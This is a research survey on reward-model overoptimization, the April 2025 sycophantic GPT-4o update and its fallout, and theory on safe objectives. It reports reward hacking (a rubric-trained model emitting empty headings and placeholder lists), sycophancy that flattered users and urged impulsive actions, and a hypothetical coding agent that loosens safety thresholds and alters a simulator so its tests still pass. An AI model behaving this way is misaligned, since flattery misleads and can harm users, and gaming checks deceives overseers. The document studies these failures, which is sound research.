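| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
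| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy selected the right answer from 10 candidates but selected a tornado from 100. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and the rise and fall in quality appears clearly only in averages over many questions.

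### Two curves for gold reward

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe these averages. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward counted from the starting model's average,

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d).

The numbers α and β depend on the method and the proxy model. Later summaries sometimes mix up the formulas. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, give the best-of-n formula for reinforcement learning.

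Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. Gold reward then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 candidates. The gain disappears at a KL divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million candidates.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula can't be exactly right for very small changes, because its slope at zero is infinite.

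Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. The two methods looked more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The size of the language model had little effect on overoptimization. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The experiment compared only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

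DPO and similar methods have the same problem, although they use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

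### Lucky errors and unfamiliar answers

Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this happens.

In the regressional version, the proxy equals true quality plus random error, and an optimizer that looks for high scores finds lucky errors along with good answers. Suppose quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Then

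expected gold reward = proxy reward × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, and one with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. The proxy overstates the quality of both answers, but answers with higher proxy rewards are still better on average, so errors of this kind alone can't make gold reward fall.

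In the extremal version, optimization produces answers unlike those in the comparisons, and for these answers the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. The untested doses of medicine are another example. Gao and colleagues expect this is the main reason gold reward fell in their experiments, and they associate it with β.

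The causal version of Goodhart's law arises when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. If informative answers tend to be long, rewarding length may produce long answers that are no more informative. In the adversarial version, the model deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models.

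Best-of-n experiments mostly test what happens when the reward model overrates some answers by chance, among the kinds of answers it was trained on, because the candidates come from the same model as the answers in the comparisons. Even so, the best of 60,000 answers may be of a kind that hardly ever appeared in the training data. Reinforcement learning can move further from that data, because each update starts from a model that earlier updates have already changed.

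Lucky errors can also do more damage than the formula implies if very large ones are not rare enough. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses this case, known as catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose one answer in s² has a proxy reward above s, so that one in a trillion scores above a million. A model that gives such answers once in a thousand times raises its average proxy reward by about 1,000, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.02. If those scores are errors, none of the improvement is real, and a KL limit won't prevent it. The paper recommends limiting Rényi divergence instead, which restricts how much a model can favour extremely rare answers.

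Errors among the best-scoring answers matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared a proxy that reverses the order of the best answers with one that reverses the order of the worst. The first looked acceptable under light optimization, but its win rate collapsed as the KL divergence grew. The paper concludes that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best answers correctly. Comparing two ordinary answers provides little direct evidence about that ranking.

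Gao and colleagues also estimated how much fresh comparisons would help. If developers train a new reward model k times, at equal distances during optimization, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that gold reward rises by β × d × log k. The new comparisons reduce only the losses associated with β. Ordinary lucky errors remain because each new reward model has its own.

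### How much M comparisons can achieve

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a model of the problem and tests it.

Their model has a large stock of possible answers. The gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p, independently of the others. People compare M pairs of answers, which someone selected without knowing their rewards or which prompt would come up. The starting model chooses among suitable answers without any knowledge of their rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained model can use the comparisons in any way it likes, as long as its average KL divergence from the starting model is at most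 K. Its average gain over μ then satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first bound comes from the KL limit. Under the starting model, the reward of the chosen answer is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and raising its average by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²). If the KL limit is K, the model can therefore gain at most σ × √(2K). For example, a limit of 8 allows a gain of at most four standard deviations.

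The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The rewards of all other answers are independent of the dataset, so choosing one of them still yields an expected reward of μ. Any expected gain over μ must come from compared answers that suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of those. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best one. The best of N independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ × √(2 log N) on average, which gives the bound. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an answer outside the data.

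Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which ranks the whole group. For large M and K, the gain from the best suitable answer in the group is within a factor of √2 of the limit. If judges make errors as the Bradley–Terry model describes, the gain still grows at the same rate.

Extra comparisons help little because this term grows only as √log M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √log M from 2.5 to 3.6, or about 1.4 times. Doubling it from 2.5 would take about 130 billion comparisons. The bound also suggests that the KL budget should grow roughly as log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one can't be used well.

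The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why quality can end up below its starting point. In the theorem's setup, answers that nobody compared are as good on average as the starting model's usual answers, so an optimizer that picks them loses only what it had gained. In the dose example, though, the options outside the data could be much worse than anything people had compared.

### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

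To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, had one language model write 600 answers to each, and grouped these into 300 pairs per prompt. The gold model picked the winner of each pair. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons on two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 on all 1,000.

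For each proxy, they then took 128 new prompts, each with 8,192 answers from the same language model. They varied the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling and recorded the highest average gold reward. They fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to these peaks, trying four functions for f. The table shows the fraction of the variation each function explained for the smallest proxy, with 1 being a perfect fit.

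| Function of M | Exact choices | Bradley–Terry choices |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The last column comes from a version in which random errors in the gold model's choices changed about a third of the labels. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They don't distinguish √log M from log M for this proxy, because the two functions have similar shapes between 600 and 300,000. For the two larger proxies with exact choices, √log M fitted significantly better, though the difference was small. With the largest proxy and a second method of optimization, for example, the figures were 0.970 and 0.963.

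That second method gave each of the 8,192 answers a weight proportional to exp(score/β), which imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It led to the same conclusions, but no language model was trained this way, and every candidate came from the model that wrote the training answers. Both methods therefore tested how well the proxies select among answers like those they were trained on. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when training produces new kinds of answers.

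The fit also doesn't confirm every assumption in the proof. None of the test answers had appeared in a comparison, so if their rewards had been independent of those in the data, the comparisons would have been useless for choosing among them. The proxies did better with more data because good answers to different prompts have features in common. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well this learning generalizes. The number of prompts and training steps also grew with M, so the curve combines the effects of all three.

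This experiment and Gao and colleagues' both used a model in place of human judges. A gold model that ranks answers by a single score can't produce the cycles that appear in human votes, and its preferences may be easier for another language model to learn than people's. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up also leaves out the gap between what judges choose and what people want. In real training, the learned reward can depart from the judges' choices while those choices also depart from what people want.

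### A checklist that the model learned to satisfy

Developers now often replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but optimization can exploit it too.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check its answers against the rubric criteria. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 questions from a different medical benchmark. GPT-4o-mini graded these answers, and so did the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much.

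Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, reaching 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 percentage points to 44. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Almost all the errors favoured the model being trained. At step 600 of the medical run, 41.5% of the criteria were accepted by GPT-4o-mini but rejected by the gold judge, while only 2.5% were rejected by GPT-4o-mini but accepted by the gold judge. Late in training, answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" whatever the question. In the science run, every late answer reached the maximum length.

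The gold judge's curve could bend downwards if the judge became stricter as the style of the answers changed, which might happen if it penalized headings and lists. A judge that was always too strict would only lower the whole curve. The empty templates make a change in strictness a less likely explanation. However, most of the results come from single training runs, and no people graded the answers.

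Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always earn a reward. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The medical peak hardly changed. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and the science score still fell by 16 points.

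### Limits on KL divergence

The standard defence is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty acted much like stopping training early, since it only made the model stop moving sooner. At the same distance from the starting model, models trained with a penalty had higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. They cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings.

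*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the limit as a last resort because it restricts the damage a faulty reward can do without fixing the reward. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs worked well with no KL penalty. Those runs trained reasoning, and at least one used fixed rule-based rewards, so they don't show that a learned reward model is safe without the penalty.

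Long training can make a model worse even when the reward is correct. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on math problems whose answers a program could check. The share of correct answers in training kept rising, but performance on a separate contest eventually fell. *ARMOR* then resumed training from the best version with different values of the penalty coefficient β. Values from 0.001 (the value used for DeepSeek-R1) to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a value of 1 prevented it but also stopped further progress.

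Huang and colleagues attribute this to the direction in which the penalty measures distance. The penalty penalizes a model for giving answers that were unlikely under the old model, but not for dropping good answers that the old model gave. When a model keeps only one of ten equally common answers, as in the earlier example, the KL divergence is just 2.3, but it would be infinite in the other direction. Their method adds a correct answer from the old model to every group of answers used in training, and it kept performance rising for longer.

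Since the rewards in this experiment were correct, the decline was a failure to generalize from the training problems. A model trained on human comparisons can decline for that reason and also because of errors in its reward.

### Stopping at the peak

Developers who have an outside measure of quality can stop training when that measure starts to fall. *EvalStop* (2026) automates this for companies that run many training jobs on shared machines. It ends a job after a set number of consecutive declines in an evaluation score and keeps the best version so far. Waiting for several declines keeps a single bad measurement from ending a job, but it wastes some computing.

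Yang and colleagues' results suggest that stopping training early can be more effective than changing the reward. In their science run without dropout, the best version had a gold score of 67.5%, about ten points above the late-training average of 57.4% with dropout. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates this advantage a little. Combining the two methods would have done better still, since the score with dropout peaked at 69.8%.

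A developer can tell when to stop optimizing only from an outside measure of quality, because the proxy reward keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. If the outside judge had the same weaknesses as the proxy, its scores would keep rising too, and the developer would see no reason to stop.

### Averaging several judges

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should reduce how much a policy can gain by exploiting any one mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such ensembles reduce overoptimization. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some faults remained because every member shared them.

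Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

Five judges reduce the variance to 20% of σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges can bring it below half of σ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

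The judges' scores also don't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives long answers two extra points. The scores would be the same whether long answers really are two points better or the judges all share a bias toward length. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds for any shared error that varies from answer to answer. Adding more judges of the same kind can't solve this, which is another identification problem. Disagreement among judges isn't a reliable warning either, because it reflects only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces.

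One experiment tested panels of up to five judges on school mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the judges picked one. The panel of five overestimated the quality of its choices much less than single judges did, but it picked a correct answer only 2.8 percentage points more often. It was right on 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% of them had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average.

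On mathematics problems, developers can detect shared errors by checking the answers. On open-ended questions, they usually have to rely on another model as the outside standard, and they can't distinguish that model's errors from errors shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab compared two such models from different families. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an answer that one model rated highly tended to get a lower rating from the other.

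## The GPT-4o update that users preferred at first

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had several measures of quality besides the rewards used in training, and most favoured the update. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. To limit the damage, staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

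The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that when a user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential.

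### A new reward for thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

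A reward can lose influence without being altered if other rewards are given more weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If ratings make up 15% of the total reward, the candid answer leads by 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.4. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Two changes that each shifted 15% of the weight to users' ratings would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would teach the model to flatter. These numbers are invented, but the example is consistent with OpenAI's account that each change had looked beneficial individually.

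The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and added fresher data. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the heavy weighting of exchanges that users had liked. In its public account, OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed. Neither account describes a test that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

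Unlike pairwise comparisons, thumbs ratings come from users who saw only one answer and chose to rate it. If flattering answers get more thumbs-up than candid ones, the difference may partly reflect who rated them and what those users had asked. But both kinds of data usually record an opinion someone formed soon after reading an answer.

### The checks before release

OpenAI first ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. The company compares the groups' thumbs ratings and usage, and asks users to choose between side-by-side answers. The people who tried the update seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version were more likely to come back daily.

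Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

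A/B tests can also shape a model without being part of its training. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful, tested those on users and released the one that did best. This resembles best-of-n sampling, applied to whole models instead of answers. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that companies that choose updates this way implicitly optimize for keeping users. One choice among a handful of versions exerts only weak pressure, but the pressure can accumulate if each update builds on the version chosen before it.

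One advantage of an A/B test over comparisons of answers to the same prompt is that it compares whole models on the mix of questions people actually ask. But it can only measure what happens while it is running.

### Approval of single replies

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

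Suppose George asks ChatGPT about five business plans, only one of which is good. If it praises only that one, he gets four disappointing replies but learns which plan to pursue. If it praises all five, he may give every reply a thumbs-up, but he can't use the praise to choose between the plans. His ratings accurately reflect how much he liked each reply, but he may not discover the problem until he has spent his savings on a bad plan.

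Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few people. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people, too few to change the average much. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases extend well beyond the few days of the April update, and they don't establish that the chatbot caused each crisis.

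### Experiments on flattering answers

Controlled experiments provide better evidence about what flattery does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticized it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who received flattering replies with those who did not.

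| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants still rated the flattering replies about 9–15% higher in quality. People who had discussed their own conflicts with the flattering chatbot also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

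Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after conversations and found them more helpful, but they were less satisfied with their social lives outside the experiment (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This difference is small, and the measure was exploratory. But a developer who saw only the conversation ratings would have concluded that the sycophantic chatbot was better.

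In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less reason for concern. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or had no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected it to push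 those choices further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened the effect, but it didn't push choices significantly further apart than with no chatbot.

This result is compatible with the harm that Cheng and colleagues found. They compared flattering advice with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. A flattering adviser can be more useful than none but still less useful than a frank one. People may also be easier to flatter about a quarrel than about an investment.

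### Extrapolation or accurate ratings

People don't seem to want unlimited flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave 398 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, either to discuss politics or get feedback on emails. On a test in which a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers, the version instructed to be objective was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and a strongly sycophantic version 9%.

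Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate either of the two sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

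Approval may therefore rise with flattery up to roughly the level of current models and then level off or fall, like the utility function v in the medicine-dose example. A reward fitted to mildly flattering answers could then overestimate how much people would like stronger flattery. If this happened in April 2025, the update failed partly because the reward was extrapolated beyond the answers it was fitted to.

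The A/B tests are evidence against this as the main explanation. Users in those tests liked the fully trained model, so the prediction that they would approve was still correct after training had changed the answers. In the laboratory experiments on overoptimization, by contrast, the later answers scored worse by the standard that the reward model had learned from. Users probably rated flattery highly, and training gave them more of it. Collecting more ratings of the new model's answers might therefore only have repeated the mistake.

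Extrapolation may still have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update as soon as it came out, so the approval in the tests evidently didn't extend to everyone. But people who complain in public are a poor sample of all users, so their complaints don't show that the average user disliked the update.

Models can also become sycophantic before they learn from any preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. In every family, the models validated users much more after learning to imitate example answers. This may help explain why ordinary chatbots flatter people, but it doesn't explain why the April version did so more than its predecessor.

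### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. In August 2025, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it still paid attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly.

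Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones. These figures could be too favourable if the evaluations shared the weaknesses of the training score.

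*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a separate audit, also found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and disagreed with users more, but ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI soon made it friendlier. In a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company promised touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end.

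Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend towards greater sycophancy across 102 other models. However, *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with simulated users and found that they were often sycophantic. In 94% of the failures it cites, the sycophancy appeared after the first reply, so ratings of opening answers would have missed most of them. Telling the models to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but also made them more likely to withhold validation from users who deserved it.

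## How much information a safe objective would need

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because people noticed the problem and the company could restore an older model. Several theorists have asked what would happen if a much more capable system pursued a flawed objective and nobody corrected it.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit something people value. In its example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

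Suppose the system starts with low revenue and quality, and none of the four numbers can fall below zero. The table shows what happens as the system gradually maximizes the objective.

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

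Following the objective works well at first. Cutting diversity from 7 to 6.9 allows revenue to rise from 1 to about 1.5. Past the midpoint, each gain in revenue requires a loss of diversity that outweighs it, but the objective keeps rising.

In this example, the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximizing any fixed objective of this kind eventually pushes true utility below any level we name. The proof assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

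An objective can include everything people value and still be unsafe if it weighs those things wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off between them, the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In another example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. Its objective matches people's values for three of the four possible settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide.

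These proofs show only that such objectives exist. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural objectives to be well aligned if training enforces close enough agreement with people's values, but they leave open how often training would produce a catastrophic one.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Working out how much information would prevent a catastrophe first requires a definition of catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes one that uses two reference values. One is the baseline, the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, since the harm may be as minor as a knocked-over vase.

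The second reference value, orthogonal value, is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program. Performance is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

At η = 1, the agent has eliminated the entire advantage that people's current world has over an arbitrary one. In one of the paper's examples, a 48 by 48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8, with about 4.1 from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from improvements people would later make. The orthogonal value is zero, so an agent that achieves 3.9 or less is at least 0.5-catastrophic.

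The usual worry is an agent that is indifferent to human preferences, not a malicious one, so Marklund and colleagues don't use the worst possible outcome as a reference value. They illustrate the difference with the building game Minecraft. A random arrangement of a billion blocks almost certainly lacks the city a player has carefully built, but it also lacks buildings shaped like giant spiders, which a player with a phobia might hate more than having no city.

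The same researchers had published a theorem about information in March 2026. An early version of the paper containing it defined the lower reference value as what a maximally competent agent would achieve while pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. The later paper calls this definition problematic because it relies on facts about what such an agent would do. Changing the definition doesn't affect the figures below because, under the theorem's assumptions, every outcome chosen without regard to human preferences has the same expected reward.

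### Attainability

The agent in the March paper knows how its environment works and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. One example is a coding agent rewarded for reducing outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. These changes could cause a catastrophic blackout. A designer who spots either trick can forbid it, but there are too many tricks to list in advance.

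An agent with no information about what people want can be safe if it is not trying to achieve anything, because random actions usually leave the world much as people have arranged it. An agent that picks an arbitrary outcome and competently brings it about is dangerous. The paper therefore sets a safety threshold between the value of uninformed actions, which is fairly high, and the value of competently pursuing an uninformed goal, which is close to zero.

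An outcome here means the whole course of events, down to every future prompt and log entry. Its attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about, averaged over all environments the designer thinks possible. The agent can seldom produce one exact outcome, even though someone might be able to describe a wonderful one in full detail.

Let t be the safety threshold, u the uninformed level, and a the attainability of the most attainable outcome, with rewards of at most 1. The theorem says that a fixed objective can be safe only if

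information ≥ (1/a) × [t × log(t/u) + (1 − t) × log((1 − t)/(1 − u))].

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Information here means how much the objective reveals about people's true reward function. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that does so with probability u. (In the general theorem, u is the average reward from pursuing an uninformed goal plus half its standard deviation. If no reward is negative, the average alone is enough.)

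Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the uninformed level is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. The bracket comes to 2.33 bits, so the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what people want. If the attainability is one in a billion, the minimum rises to 2.3 billion bits.

### A million contingency plans

A simple case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose each outcome independently has a 1% chance of being safe, with a reward of 1, and is otherwise unsafe, with a reward of 0. We sort the outcomes at random into a million groups. After the designer fixes the objective, we pick one group at random, and the agent can attain only outcomes in that group.

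The agent will choose the outcome in the group that scores highest under the objective. The designer doesn't know which group the agent will choose from, so the top-scoring outcome in every group matters. If the objective contains no information, each of these outcomes has a 1% chance of being safe. To reach the threshold, they must be safe half the time on average.

The objective then has to select safe outcomes 50 times as often as chance would, and unsafe ones about half as often. Averaging the logarithms of these two ratios gives 0.5 × 5.64 − 0.5 × 0.99 = 2.33 bits for each group. Because rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so a million groups require 2.3 million bits.

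The designer can't save information by concentrating on some of the groups. Guaranteeing a safe outcome in half of them would take 6.6 bits for each group in that half, which averages 3.3 bits per group overall.

An answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit, so a designer who relied only on pairwise comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. Real answers usually supply less. If a judge picks the better option 73% of the time, each answer supplies at most 0.16 bits, and the minimum rises to more than 14 million comparisons.

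### An unmeasured number

The table shows how the bound changes with the two quantities, for a threshold of 0.5.

| Attainability | Uninformed level of 1 in 100 | Uninformed level of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23 bits | 90 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits | 9,000 bits |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 9 million bits |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 9 billion bits |

Lowering the uninformed level by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the bound by less than four, while lowering attainability by a factor of 1,000 multiplies it by 1,000. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on attainability, which nobody has measured. The March paper suggests that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, but this is a guess.

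The paper also says that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, so a full plan could take millions or billions of terabytes. The theorem requires much less when safe outcomes are fairly common. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, the designer needs only a few bits to point to a safe one, however long its full description is. A world of a billion Minecraft blocks with 440 possible types takes about a gigabyte to describe exactly, but most of that would specify details no player cares about.

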